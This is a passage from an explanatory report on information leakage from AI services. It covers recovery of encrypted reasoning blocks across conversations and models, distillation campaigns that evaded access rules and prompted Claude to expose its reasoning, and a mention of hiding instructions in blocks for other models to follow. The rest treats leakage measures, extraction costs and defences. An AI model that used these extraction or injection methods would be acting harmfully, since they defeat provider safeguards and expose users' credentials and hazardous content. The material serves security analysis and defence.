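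The encryption stopped customers from reading or altering a block, but the providers did not tie each block to the conversation, customer and model that produced it. Green found that blocks could be reused in other conversations. Panfilov and colleagues built on this work and found that blocks also worked from other users' accounts and, in many cases, with other models from the same provider. They inferred from their experiments that each provider used a single key for all its blocks.

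A provider's best model may have strong defences against revealing its reasoning, while a cheaper model has weaker ones. If both can read the same block, the reasoning is only as safe as the weaker model. In July almost any Claude model could read any other's blocks. The exception was Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, whose blocks only it could read. The GPT-5.6 models could read blocks from every earlier GPT model in the test, and the Gemini models could read one another's.

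The researchers had no original traces to compare with the recovered text, so they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported and charged for. On 120 programming problems, the two were usually close, so the weaker model probably had not just summarised the reasoning, though a paraphrase of the right length would also pass this check. The recovered text was also more detailed than the providers' own summaries. It sometimes contained passwords or personal details that appeared nowhere in the user's input, which is stronger evidence that the text came from the block.

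#### Personal data in public blocks

Programmers often publish logs of their sessions with coding assistants, including the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 315,320 of these blocks from public repositories. They recovered about one item for every 574 blocks: 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to services.

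Sessions by real users yielded 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. The researchers report these separately from the totals, which suggests that some of the other items came from tests or demonstrations. The people affected could do little to protect themselves. Some had removed private details from the readable part of a log without knowing that the block also contained them. In other cases, the model had taken the details from its stored memory of the user.

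The recovered reasoning also included hazardous information that the model had left out of its visible answer when refusing a request. Because users cannot read a block, an attacker could hide instructions in one and publish it for someone else's model to follow.

Extracting a model's hidden reasoning is more clearly a security breach than collecting its ordinary answers. Providers let customers read the answers, but they try to keep the reasoning secret by encrypting it and training their models not to disclose it.

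### Three disclosures in September

#### The US government's advisory

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (8 September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

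According to the agencies, the companies reached the American models through the developers' own APIs, cloud platforms that also offer the models, and relays that obscure who sent each request. They also used proxies known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of programmers to share. When a provider blocked one route, software automatically moved the queries to another. The companies also checked the answers for signs that a provider had deliberately made them worse, a countermeasure the agencies recommend.

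#### Anthropic's larger count

Anthropic published much higher figures the same month. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies, two of which, Xiaomi and SenseTime, are not on the agencies' list.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May–July |
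| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May–July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Better detection may explain part of the increase. The figures don't measure how much text went into training. Alibaba also used Claude for its own AI research, and most of the Zhipu traffic that Anthropic examined over ten days served to clean up reasoning traces that Zhipu had already collected.

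Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The campaign's software made Claude write its reasoning in the visible answer, and Alibaba used the results to train three versions of its Qwen model. Moonshot and DeepSeek reused encrypted reasoning blocks in new sessions, exploiting the same type of fault that Panfilov and colleagues described.

Some companies used their own customers' questions to collect answers from Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests that were meant for its Kimi models, showed customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges. DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who used coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but later replayed their conversations through Claude.

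The forwarded requests contained names, email addresses and company data. For example, an engineer building a system for a Chinese state-owned company exposed internal code and working credentials to Anthropic while believing that only Kimi was involved. Because of this forwarding, anyone testing Kimi during those ten days may have been testing Claude.

A company could also obtain Claude's answers without querying Claude. SenseTime bought logged conversations from data vendors, who had collected them through intermediary services. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own intermediary service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

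#### OpenAI's July campaign

On 30 September OpenAI disclosed a campaign to recover its models' encrypted reasoning. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates* (2026), the activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 attempted requests from more than 4,000 users. It then found related patterns among more than 15,000 users and stopped the campaign on 28 July.

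These numbers are far smaller than Anthropic's, but a successful request could yield a full reasoning trace. The figure of 16,000 is the number of attempts, not the number of traces the operators obtained.

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, for the news site CyberScoop, that the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and had a model transcribe it in another. This happened before Panfilov and colleagues published their paper. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, and OpenAI has since closed the route. Academics, OpenAI and Anthropic all describe the fault, so its existence is well supported, but it is harder to establish who exploited it.

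### Who sent the queries?

Anthropic gave the most detail about attribution in February. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers through request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a query. The accounts also shared payment methods and sent queries in coordinated bursts. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, and compared the timing of the queries with MiniMax's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms.

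A match with a named employee is stronger evidence than a shared proxy. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account's proxy does not identify which company sent a query. This makes it harder to be sure that Alibaba was responsible for all 151 million exchanges.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's findings because it has not published the logs. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because the accused companies compete with it and in February it used the findings to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China.

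OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. Johnson noted that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution, and the company told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Anthropic's account of Moonshot using a similar method gives OpenAI's claim some support. But the two companies share information about distillation through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, so their conclusions may not be independent.

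The agencies' account has errors that weaken it. They list the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Later updates to V3 might explain why those two are listed, but then the dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and run, so using it required no access to a remote algorithm.

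#### What the accused have replied

The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. None of the three accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In June, Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months after the article appeared.

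The Chinese government rejected the September advisory within a day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to the Associated Press's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and without legal basis. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

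Both Anthropic and the US agencies accept that distillation is a normal technique. They object to the use of false identities and stolen payment details, and to the evasion of access rules. Neither ministry specifically addressed these objections in its reported reply.

Some large American companies share part of China's concern. In July Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised data collection, according to Caixin's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Caixin also quotes a Chinese intellectual property specialist as saying that US companies lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A lawsuit would have given the accused companies a chance to challenge the evidence.

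#### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, made the more specific accusation that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The agencies repeated it in September, writing that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3.

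Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Xia joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would deserve a Guinness World Record. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

Xia's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. A smaller contribution is still possible, because a developer can add new examples late in training and MiniMax had redirected its queries to a new Claude model within a day.

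Anthropic's September account gives the Fable claim little support. It says Moonshot sent its queries overwhelmingly to Opus, a less capable line of Claude models. Among the cases Anthropic chose to publish, the only attempt on Fable was by Zhipu, which gave up and switched to other models. The government may have evidence from elsewhere, but it has not published any. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, found researchers complaining about the lack of published evidence in July, and some pointed to technical innovations in K3.

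Similarities between two models' writing could be evidence of copying that doesn't depend on private logs. Panfilov and colleagues gave K3 the opening of Opus 4.8's recovered reasoning on a physics problem. K3 continued with the same method as Opus, then began its answer with the same heading and a nearly identical sentence. This one example is weak evidence, because the researchers had supplied Opus's opening and the method is standard.

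### How much of a rival's ability comes from distillation?

The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a large campaign can still contribute little to the finished model. A large model normally learns from trillions of tokens of general text before any distillation, and billions of tokens from American models would be roughly a thousandth of that.

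The quantity of text collected can also understate its effect, because a small amount of well-chosen text late in training can change a model's abilities a great deal. Anthropic reports that distillation in its own research produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but it published no figures for those gains. The result makes a substantial benefit to Qwen or Kimi plausible but does not measure it.

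The result of distillation also depends on the student model. When Jagielski and colleagues distilled an image classifier trained on a billion private photographs, the student gained little of the original's advantage. A language model's reasoning trace conveys far more than an image label, but a company still needs a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it. Anthropic says that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

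The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million, arguing that it leaves out the cost of the extracted data. Even if they are right, the higher cost wouldn't establish how well the model would have performed without that data.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a different conclusion, telling an audience in Dallas that Chinese companies distil American models and so "can never get ahead of us". That would be reasonable to expect of a student model that only imitated one teacher model, but less so of a company that combines several teachers, uses them to grade its own model's attempts and also does original research.

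To measure how much distillation improved a model, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with the extracted answers and once without. If the first version scored 80 on a coding test and the second 72, distillation would account for the eight-point difference. Anthropic has published no such comparison for any of the seven companies' models. The companies could make the most accurate comparison because they have both the original models and the collected answers. Anthropic could make a rougher one by training an openly available Qwen model on the exchanges in its logs.

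## How is leakage measured and its risk rated?

Comparing models trained with and without the extracted answers would measure what a rival gained from a past leak. A platform also needs to know in advance how much its answers reveal, what it would cost someone to collect them, and how urgently to respond. Information theory gives precise measures of how much an answer reveals. Estimating cost and urgency takes more judgement, and large technology companies disagree about which leaks deserve a response.

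### Two ways to count a leak

Suppose a secret is equally likely to be any of eight values, and a query asks whether it is 5. The observer starts with 3 bits of uncertainty, because 2³ = 8. One time in eight the answer is yes, and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise seven values remain, which is log₂7 = 2.81 bits. The average uncertainty left is therefore 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, and the query leaks 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits. This measure is called Shannon leakage, or mutual information:

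Shannon leakage = uncertainty before − average uncertainty after

Min-entropy leakage measures how much an answer improves the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Before the query, that chance is 1/8. After a yes, the guess is certain to be right, and after a no it is right one time in seven. The overall chance is (1/8 × 1) + (7/8 × 1/7) = 1/4. The chance has doubled, and each doubling counts as one bit:

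min-entropy leakage = log₂(chance after ÷ chance before) = log₂(1/4 ÷ 1/8) = 1 bit

If the query had asked whether the secret was 4 or less, it would have leaked 1 bit by both measures. An observer who must guess after a single query does equally well with either question. But only Shannon leakage reflects the advantage of splitting the possibilities evenly when the observer can keep asking. Three such questions always identify the secret, while asking about one value at a time can take seven.

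Both measures are averages, but in this example a yes leaks all 3 bits and a no leaks only 0.19. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) distinguishes the leakage of one output from the average and worst-case leakage over all outputs. The worst case matters more if each secret belongs to a different customer, because the average can be low even when one customer's secret leaks.

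#### Which measure suits which threat

Suppose a service gives every customer an 80-bit access key. One fault reveals the last ten bits of every key, while a second reveals the whole key of one customer in eight and nothing about the rest. The Shannon leakage is 10 bits in both cases. But a thief who gets one guess at a customer's key succeeds one time in 2⁷⁰ with the first fault and about one time in eight with the second.

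Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, credit the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith with finding programs that differ in this way. They associate Shannon leakage with an observer who can guess without limit, so it suits the search for the lender's cut-off. They associate min-entropy leakage with an observer who has only one guess, so it suits a login page that locks after one wrong password.

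Min-entropy leakage can also miss a real leak. In the earlier example of an employer testing job applicants against a hospital's model, 1% of applicants had been patients, and a flag raised that chance to 1.5%. The flag doesn't change the best guess about any applicant, which is "never a patient" and is right for 99% of them, so the min-entropy leakage is exactly zero. It would still be zero if a better test raised the chance for flagged applicants to 40%, which could easily lose them the job.

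A more flexible measure, g-leakage, deals with this by giving each guess a score that depends on the true secret. The employer in the example might value finding one former patient far more than avoiding a false alarm. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) explains that the score can also represent an observer who has several tries, wants only part of the secret, or benefits from a near miss. With two guesses at the eight-value secret, for instance, the query raises the chance of success from 2/8 to 3/8.

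A platform seldom knows what its observers want, but it can still calculate an upper limit on leakage. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) cites a theorem that leakage under any scoring rule cannot exceed the largest possible min-entropy leakage. For a yes-or-no answer that maximum is 1 bit, so one answer can at most double what any observer expects to gain. The limit soon becomes loose as answers accumulate, since ten allow a factor of 1,024.

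#### From bits to queries

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use Shannon leakage to estimate an observer's query budget:

queries ≈ log₂(1 ÷ accepted chance of failure) ÷ bits leaked per query

If each answer leaks 0.01 bits about what the observer wants to know, and the observer accepts a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives 6.64 ÷ 0.01 = 664 queries. Kaneko and Baldwin tested the relationship on seven language models, using attacks that adapted to each answer. Doubling the leakage roughly halved the number of queries needed. The attacks needed about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer text, about a hundred when the attacker also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the model's full reasoning.

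Kaneko and Baldwin overstate the formula by presenting it as a strict minimum. If a service always answers a yes-or-no question truthfully, one query leaks 1 bit and is enough to learn the answer, yet the formula gives a minimum of about seven queries at a 1% failure rate. It works better as a rule of thumb for noisy answers, where the observer has to accumulate evidence.

### Estimating leakage from samples

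All these measures require the probability of each output for each secret. Researchers have worked out these probabilities by hand for some systems. *Symbolic Quantitative Information Flow for Probabilistic Programs* (2024) mentions census data, voting protocols and Google's Topics API, a proposed alternative to advertising cookies. Most commercial services are too complicated to analyse by hand.

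The owner can instead run the service many times on known secrets, record the outputs, and train a classifier to guess each secret from its output. If there are two equally common secrets and the classifier is right 62% of the time, the estimated min-entropy leakage is log₂(0.62 ÷ 0.5) = 0.31 bits.

Older tools count how often each output follows each secret, so they have no basis for predicting the secret behind a new output. The F-BLEAU tool also uses similar outputs. If response times of 211 and 213 milliseconds both came from the same secret, it will predict that secret for 212 milliseconds. On one simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, F-BLEAU needed 333 examples to come within 5% of the lowest achievable error rate, while counting needed 35,016.

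The nearest-neighbour shortcut fails if neighbouring outputs are unrelated. On a system that Cherubin and colleagues designed to mislead it, the method needed 29,863 examples, while counting needed 22,908. No method is best for every system, so F-BLEAU tries several and keeps the one that settles fastest.

Cherubin and colleagues also tested timing data from the chips in European passports. A flaw had let someone recognise a passport, and so track its holder, by replaying an old message and timing the reply. Researchers had proposed padding the response times to hide the timing difference. In two of the four sets of padded data, an older tool called leakiEst found no evidence of a leak. F-BLEAU's classifier recognised the passport in those two sets with 51% and 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

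Cherubin and colleagues take both results as proof of a working attack, but this is doubtful for the 51%. Each test used only a quarter of about 1,000 examples, so chance alone could easily produce a one-point difference. F-BLEAU does not calculate confidence intervals, so a platform that uses it needs another way to tell a small leak from noise.

Classifier-based estimates also tend to be too low, because a better classifier might extract more information. When Cherubin and colleagues added noise to real locations in San Francisco, F-BLEAU estimated 1.86 bits of leakage, while the true figure was 1.99. F-BLEAU also assumes that the list of secrets is finite and that the system stays the same throughout the test. A frequently updated ranker doesn't meet the second assumption.

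#### Estimates for model extraction

Sampling is harder when the secret is the model itself, because the platform has only one set of parameters and would have to train many alternative models to see how their answers differ. *AIRAVATA* (Duddu and Rao, 2019) avoids this by using published results and expert judgement. Its Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, connects five types of attack to six facts about a neural network, such as its number of layers and the values of its parameters. Learning all six facts counts as "High" leakage, three to five as "Medium" and fewer as "Low".

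AIRAVATA assigns a 74% probability of High leakage when a remote observer infers the network's design from its answers and then trains a surrogate. Adding a timing attack does not change this probability, because timing reveals only the number of layers, which the observer already knows.

The 74% is calculated from a table that Duddu and Rao drew up and is not a success rate from real attacks. The table lists all 32 combinations of attacks and marks each fact as learned or not. It therefore already assumed that this combination reveals everything, and the percentage largely reflects how far 32 rows can shift the network's starting assumptions.

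AIRAVATA's figures in bits measure how well each fact about a model predicts a rating of Low, Medium or High, and they are easy to misread. AIRAVATA assigns 0.37 bits to the type of neuron and only 0.23 to the parameter values, although the parameters contain almost everything the model has learned. The framework is useful for spotting attacks that duplicate each other, but a platform that wants to know how easily someone could copy its model should train a surrogate and record its fidelity as the number of queries grows.

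### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record. To apply it to a model, the developer adds random noise during training so that the result would have been almost as likely without that record:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped, for every possible result. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more noise and less leakage. Whatever an observer does with the trained model, the odds that a given record was in the data can rise by a factor of at most e^ε, or 1.44 × ε bits. For a job applicant with a 1% chance of having been a patient, the limits are:

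| ε | Largest possible rise in the odds | Highest possible probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 2.7% |
| 4 | 54.6 times | 35.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 96.8% |

A developer can truthfully advertise differential privacy with an ε of 8 while guaranteeing this applicant almost nothing. Real attacks may succeed far less often than the guarantee allows, but the guarantee alone doesn't ensure that they will. An ε of 1 gives much more useful protection. With it, a membership test that wrongly flags 0.1% of outsiders could catch at most 0.27% of the people whose records are in the data.

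The limit covers the trained model as a whole, so sending more queries cannot push leakage above it. Retraining on the same records can raise leakage past the limit, because the ε values of the training runs add up. Many practical versions also allow a small probability that the limit fails.

Developers often use DP-SGD, a training method that adds noise to each update. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) proves that the noise step alone determines the worst-case risk that someone reconstructs the data. An assessor can therefore calculate that risk without analysing the rest of the training process.

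Differential privacy deliberately leaves the model's function unprotected, because a model that revealed nothing learned from its data would be useless. The lender's approval rule hardly depends on any single customer's record, so protecting each record does not hide the rule. If the lender trained its formula with differential privacy but returned exact scores, an observer could still recover the three weights and the constant with four queries. Differential privacy also gives less protection to text that appears in many records. If ten records contain the same letter, the limit for the letter is 10ε. A system prompt gets no protection because it was never in the training data.

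### Assessing a service

An assessment starts with a list of secrets, who might want each one, and how long it stays valuable.

The next step is to list everything that leaves the service, including outputs that people don't usually think of as answers. Proofpoint's scores appeared in the headers of returned mail. Some relays reported how much of a prompt came from a cache, and three language-model providers sent customers encrypted reasoning. Response times, packet sizes, error messages and explanations also belong on the list.

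The platform then attacks its own service with the best published method, using only the access an outsider would have. AIShield's *Vulnerability Analysis* (2024), a sample report from a security vendor, describes such a test, in which 20,000 queries to a text classifier produced a stolen copy with 73% "relative accuracy". It recommends a "critical" defence and the vendor's own products. The summary gives neither the cost of the queries nor the value of the model, so a reader cannot tell whether the model would be worth stealing.

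A self-test also shows only what current methods can extract. A better method can cut extraction time from months to hours, as Chen and colleagues' method did for one layer of a digit classifier. A platform should repeat the test whenever a much better attack appears.

#### A worked costing

The last step is to convert the query budget into money and time and compare both with the value of the secret. Suppose an online shop's fraud filter approves or refuses each order, and the shop changes the filter every 30 days. In the shop's tests, a surrogate matches the filter's decision on 90% of orders after 20,000 queries and on 97% after 200,000.

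In this hypothetical example, each query costs $0.002. An account costs $5 to open and can send 1,000 queries a day, and building the surrogate costs $8,000 in skilled labour. A fraudster would gain $3,000 a week from the 90% copy and $3,500 from the 97% copy.

| | 90% copy, 10 accounts | 97% copy, 10 accounts | 97% copy, 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query fees | $40 | $400 | $400 |
| Accounts | $50 | $50 | $500 |
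| Labour | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Total cost | $8,090 | $8,450 | $8,900 |
| Days spent collecting answers | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Days left to use the copy | 28 | 10 | 28 |
| Fraudster's gain | $12,000 | $5,000 | $14,000 |
| Profit | $3,910 | −$3,450 | $5,100 |

The more faithful copy loses money with ten accounts, because the filter changes soon after the fraudster finishes making it, but it is the best option with 100 accounts. The price of a query hardly matters in any column, and doubling it would add only $40 to the cost of the 90% copy.

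The table covers one month. If the fraudster can reuse the same software after the filter changes, the next 90% copy costs $90 instead of $8,090, and the monthly profit rises to $11,910. Counting the full labour cost in every attack would therefore badly understate the risk.

The fraudster's profit helps predict whether an attack will happen, but the shop should base its spending on its own losses. A thief who resells a $500 phone for $200 gains less than the shop loses. This comparison works poorly for personal data, because a medical record may sell for very little even if its exposure leads to someone losing a job. The platform therefore has to consider the harm to that person as well as the price an observer would pay.

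### How security guidance classifies extraction

Once a platform has measured a leak, its security team has to describe it in terms that others recognise. NIST classes model extraction as a privacy attack, alongside membership inference. That label suits a leaked patient record better than a copied scoring formula, which may contain nothing private. According to a comparison by Kiribuchi and colleagues, MITRE ATLAS classes model extraction as exfiltration through a model's API, which emphasises how the information got out.

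OWASP, best known for its list of common web vulnerabilities, also publishes a top ten for language-model applications. The 2025 edition has separate entries for sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage. It covers model extraction under "unbounded consumption", its entry on excessive use of a service.

Different schemes can therefore classify the same event differently. NIST and MITRE ATLAS each have an entry for extracting a system prompt, but Kiribuchi and colleagues count it as prompt injection because they sort attacks by technique. Someone comparing incident statistics from two organisations would need to check which scheme each one used. None of these schemes gives a severity for a particular leak.

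Microsoft does, in its *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. The rating depends on what an observer can infer through the model and how confidential Microsoft considers that information:

| What the observer infers | Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
| A training record, or a sensitive fact in one | Important | Moderate | Low |
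| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |
| The system prompt | Not in scope | Not in scope | Not in scope |

These ratings apply only if an attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence/accuracy", which Microsoft does not quantify. Microsoft (2023) rates the theft of weights from badly configured storage under its ordinary category for information disclosure.

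The ratings rank threats to the platform's own property highest. Copying a confidential model is rated critical, while reconstructing a confidential record is rated only important. Membership inference is rated moderate at most, even though it can reveal a person's diagnosis.

### What bug bounties accept

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Its rules show which leaks a company is willing to treat as flaws, and these rules cover fewer leaks than the security guidance does.

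Google (2023) accepted reports of model theft only if someone extracted the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. It accepted reports of training-data extraction if the extraction revealed sensitive, non-public information, and reports of system-prompt extraction if the prompt contained something sensitive.

In October 2025 Google launched a separate programme for AI flaws. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it covers the theft of model parameters but not jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules. Another report, *Google launches AI vulnerability reward program*, describes the qualifying parameters as "complete, detailed, and confidential". Recovering a single layer of a Google model, as Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI's models, would probably not qualify. Distillation would not qualify either, because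 a student model has its own parameters.

Google's vulnerability rewards suggest that it worries more about its users' accounts than about model theft. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025) reports rewards of up to $5,000 for model theft, while SecurityWeek reports up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data.

Microsoft counts more kinds of copy as model stealing. Its example is a functionally equivalent copy made from the model's answers alone, which need not have the original's parameters. Microsoft's bounty programme for its Copilot assistant pays up to $8,000 for inferring secrets through the model. The programme's highest reward is $30,000, according to Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities*.

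OpenAI, by contrast, launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that may not count as conventional security vulnerabilities, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty for AI abuse risks*. The program accepts reports of model output that reveals proprietary information about reasoning, and of ways to get around OpenAI's controls on automated use. A researcher who recovers a hidden reasoning trace can therefore report it there, although OpenAI may handle it as a safety problem rather than a security one.

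### Why standard severity scores fit badly

Most security teams rate flaws with CVSS, under which Proofpoint's leak received scores of both 9.1 and 3.7. CVSS rates a loss of confidentiality only as none, low or high. If anyone can query the lender over the internet without special access, a low loss scores 5.3 and a high loss scores 7.5.

Each of the ten queries used to find the lender's cut-off removes one bit of uncertainty. The score, however, rises by 2.2 points all at once, at the query where the assessor decides that the loss has gone from low to high, and two careful assessors could choose different queries.

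CVSS also has no field for the number of queries or their cost. It rates the complexity of an attack as low or high, depending mainly on whether the attack relies on conditions outside the attacker's control. A model that someone can copy with 41 queries could get the same rating as one that takes two billion. The base score does not change over time, even after the lender moves its cut-off and the old one becomes worthless.

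A platform can avoid some of these problems by recording the test result next to the score. The shop would record a 90% copy in two days for about $8,000, along with the dates of the test and the next filter change. For a model trained on personal records, the most useful figure is the risk to the most exposed person, because an average can look safe even when a few people's records are easy to detect.

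## Does withholding detail protect the platform?

If someone can copy most of an online shop's fraud filter for about $8,000, the shop can try to make copying more expensive by revealing less in each answer. It could round its scores, return only a decision, add random noise or remove features that outsiders misuse. Language-model providers can also hide or summarise their models' reasoning. All of these measures take something away from honest users, and some barely slow an observer down.

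### Rounded scores

Rounding a score removes digits that an observer could otherwise use to solve for the weights. In the earlier logistic example, the secret formula was 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 3. When the service rounded its probabilities to two decimal places, an observer comparing the outputs for (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) calculated the first weight as 1.65 instead of 2.

Two better-chosen inputs almost eliminate the error. The input (−2, 0, 0) has a score of −1, and (−1, 0, 0) has a score of 1. The service returns 0.27 and 0.73, which convert back to −0.995 and 0.995, so the first weight comes out as 1.99. The probability changes fastest with the score near 0.5, so a rounding error there distorts the score about 25 times less than the same error near 0.99.

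With coarser rounding, the observer needs more queries. If the service rounds to the nearest 10%, its answer switches from 20% to 30% where the true probability is 25%. A binary search can find an input at that switch in about twenty queries, which gives the observer an exact equation. The observer still learns more than from labels alone, because the switches at 25% and 75% correspond to known scores of −1.10 and 1.10, which fix the constant that labels alone cannot determine.

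Withholding detail prevents honest customers from telling similar cases apart. A shop with time to check 100 orders by hand wants to check the riskiest 100, but if 400 orders all have a rounded score of 90%, it can't tell from the scores which 100 those are.

### Decisions without scores

Returning only a label, without probabilities, does little to protect a simple model. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 50 times as many queries to extract their logistic models from labels as from probabilities, but at Google's minimum price in 2016, the extra queries raised the cost of a copy from two cents to only about a dollar.

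Copying a neural network exactly takes far more queries when the platform returns only labels instead of precise scores. A competitor who wants an accurate but not exact copy can avoid most of those queries by training a surrogate model on the labels. A spammer may not need a copy, because a yes or no is enough to find a message that gets through.

Hiding scores doesn't prevent membership inference either. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues made many small changes to each record and checked how often the predicted label changed. Labels tend to be more stable for training records, because those records usually lie further from the model's decision boundary. The attacks worked about as well as ones that used the model's confidence scores. The defences that worked changed how the model was trained, using differential privacy or strong regularisation,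 which limits how closely a model fits individual examples.

Labels also hide how close a decision was. An applicant who fell just short of approval gets the same refusal as one who had no chance, and neither can tell whether a small change would help.

### Random noise

If the lender adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, a single answer is typically wrong by about 1. Averaging n answers to the same query divides the noise by √n, so the average of 400 answers is typically wrong by only 0.05. The lender can prevent this by always returning the same noisy answer to the same input. The observer can then use slightly different inputs, or larger ones that make the noise small by comparison.

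An honest applicant applies only once, so they cannot average out the noise. If the lender approves scores above zero, an applicant with a true score of 0.5 should be approved, but the noise would cause a refusal 31% of the time. The lender could base its decision on the true score and add noise only to the score it displays. The decisions would then be correct, but they would reveal the cut-off as precisely as before.

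Differential privacy adds noise during training, so an observer cannot average it out by repeating a query. However, it protects individual records and does not hide the lender's formula.

### Removing API options

In 2024, researchers found the hidden width of OpenAI's models by relying on two API features that let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens and see the probabilities of the most likely ones.

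Carlini and colleagues estimated that having both features made their attack about ten times cheaper, and suggested that providers could forbid customers to use them in the same request. This restriction would make the attack more expensive but would not prevent it. An observer who can still adjust scores can use the slower, label-only search to find the adjustment at which one token overtakes another. That adjustment equals the difference between their original scores.

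Some developers had good reasons to use both features together. A company sorting customer complaints might restrict a model to the answers "refund" and "repair", then use the probability of each to decide which complaints a person should check. If the provider blocks the combination, the company can still get an answer but not its probability.

Withholding detail also deprives customers of a way to check on the provider. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that the pattern in a model's scores works as a fingerprint, which customers could use to detect unannounced changes to the model.

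### Summarised reasoning

Providers have become more secretive about reasoning traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary and put the full text in an encrypted field, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, an AWS guide for cloud customers. Google showed Gemini's traces at first but soon hid them. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, the likely reason was fear of distillation, and some prominent early research on reasoning had relied on Gemini's traces.

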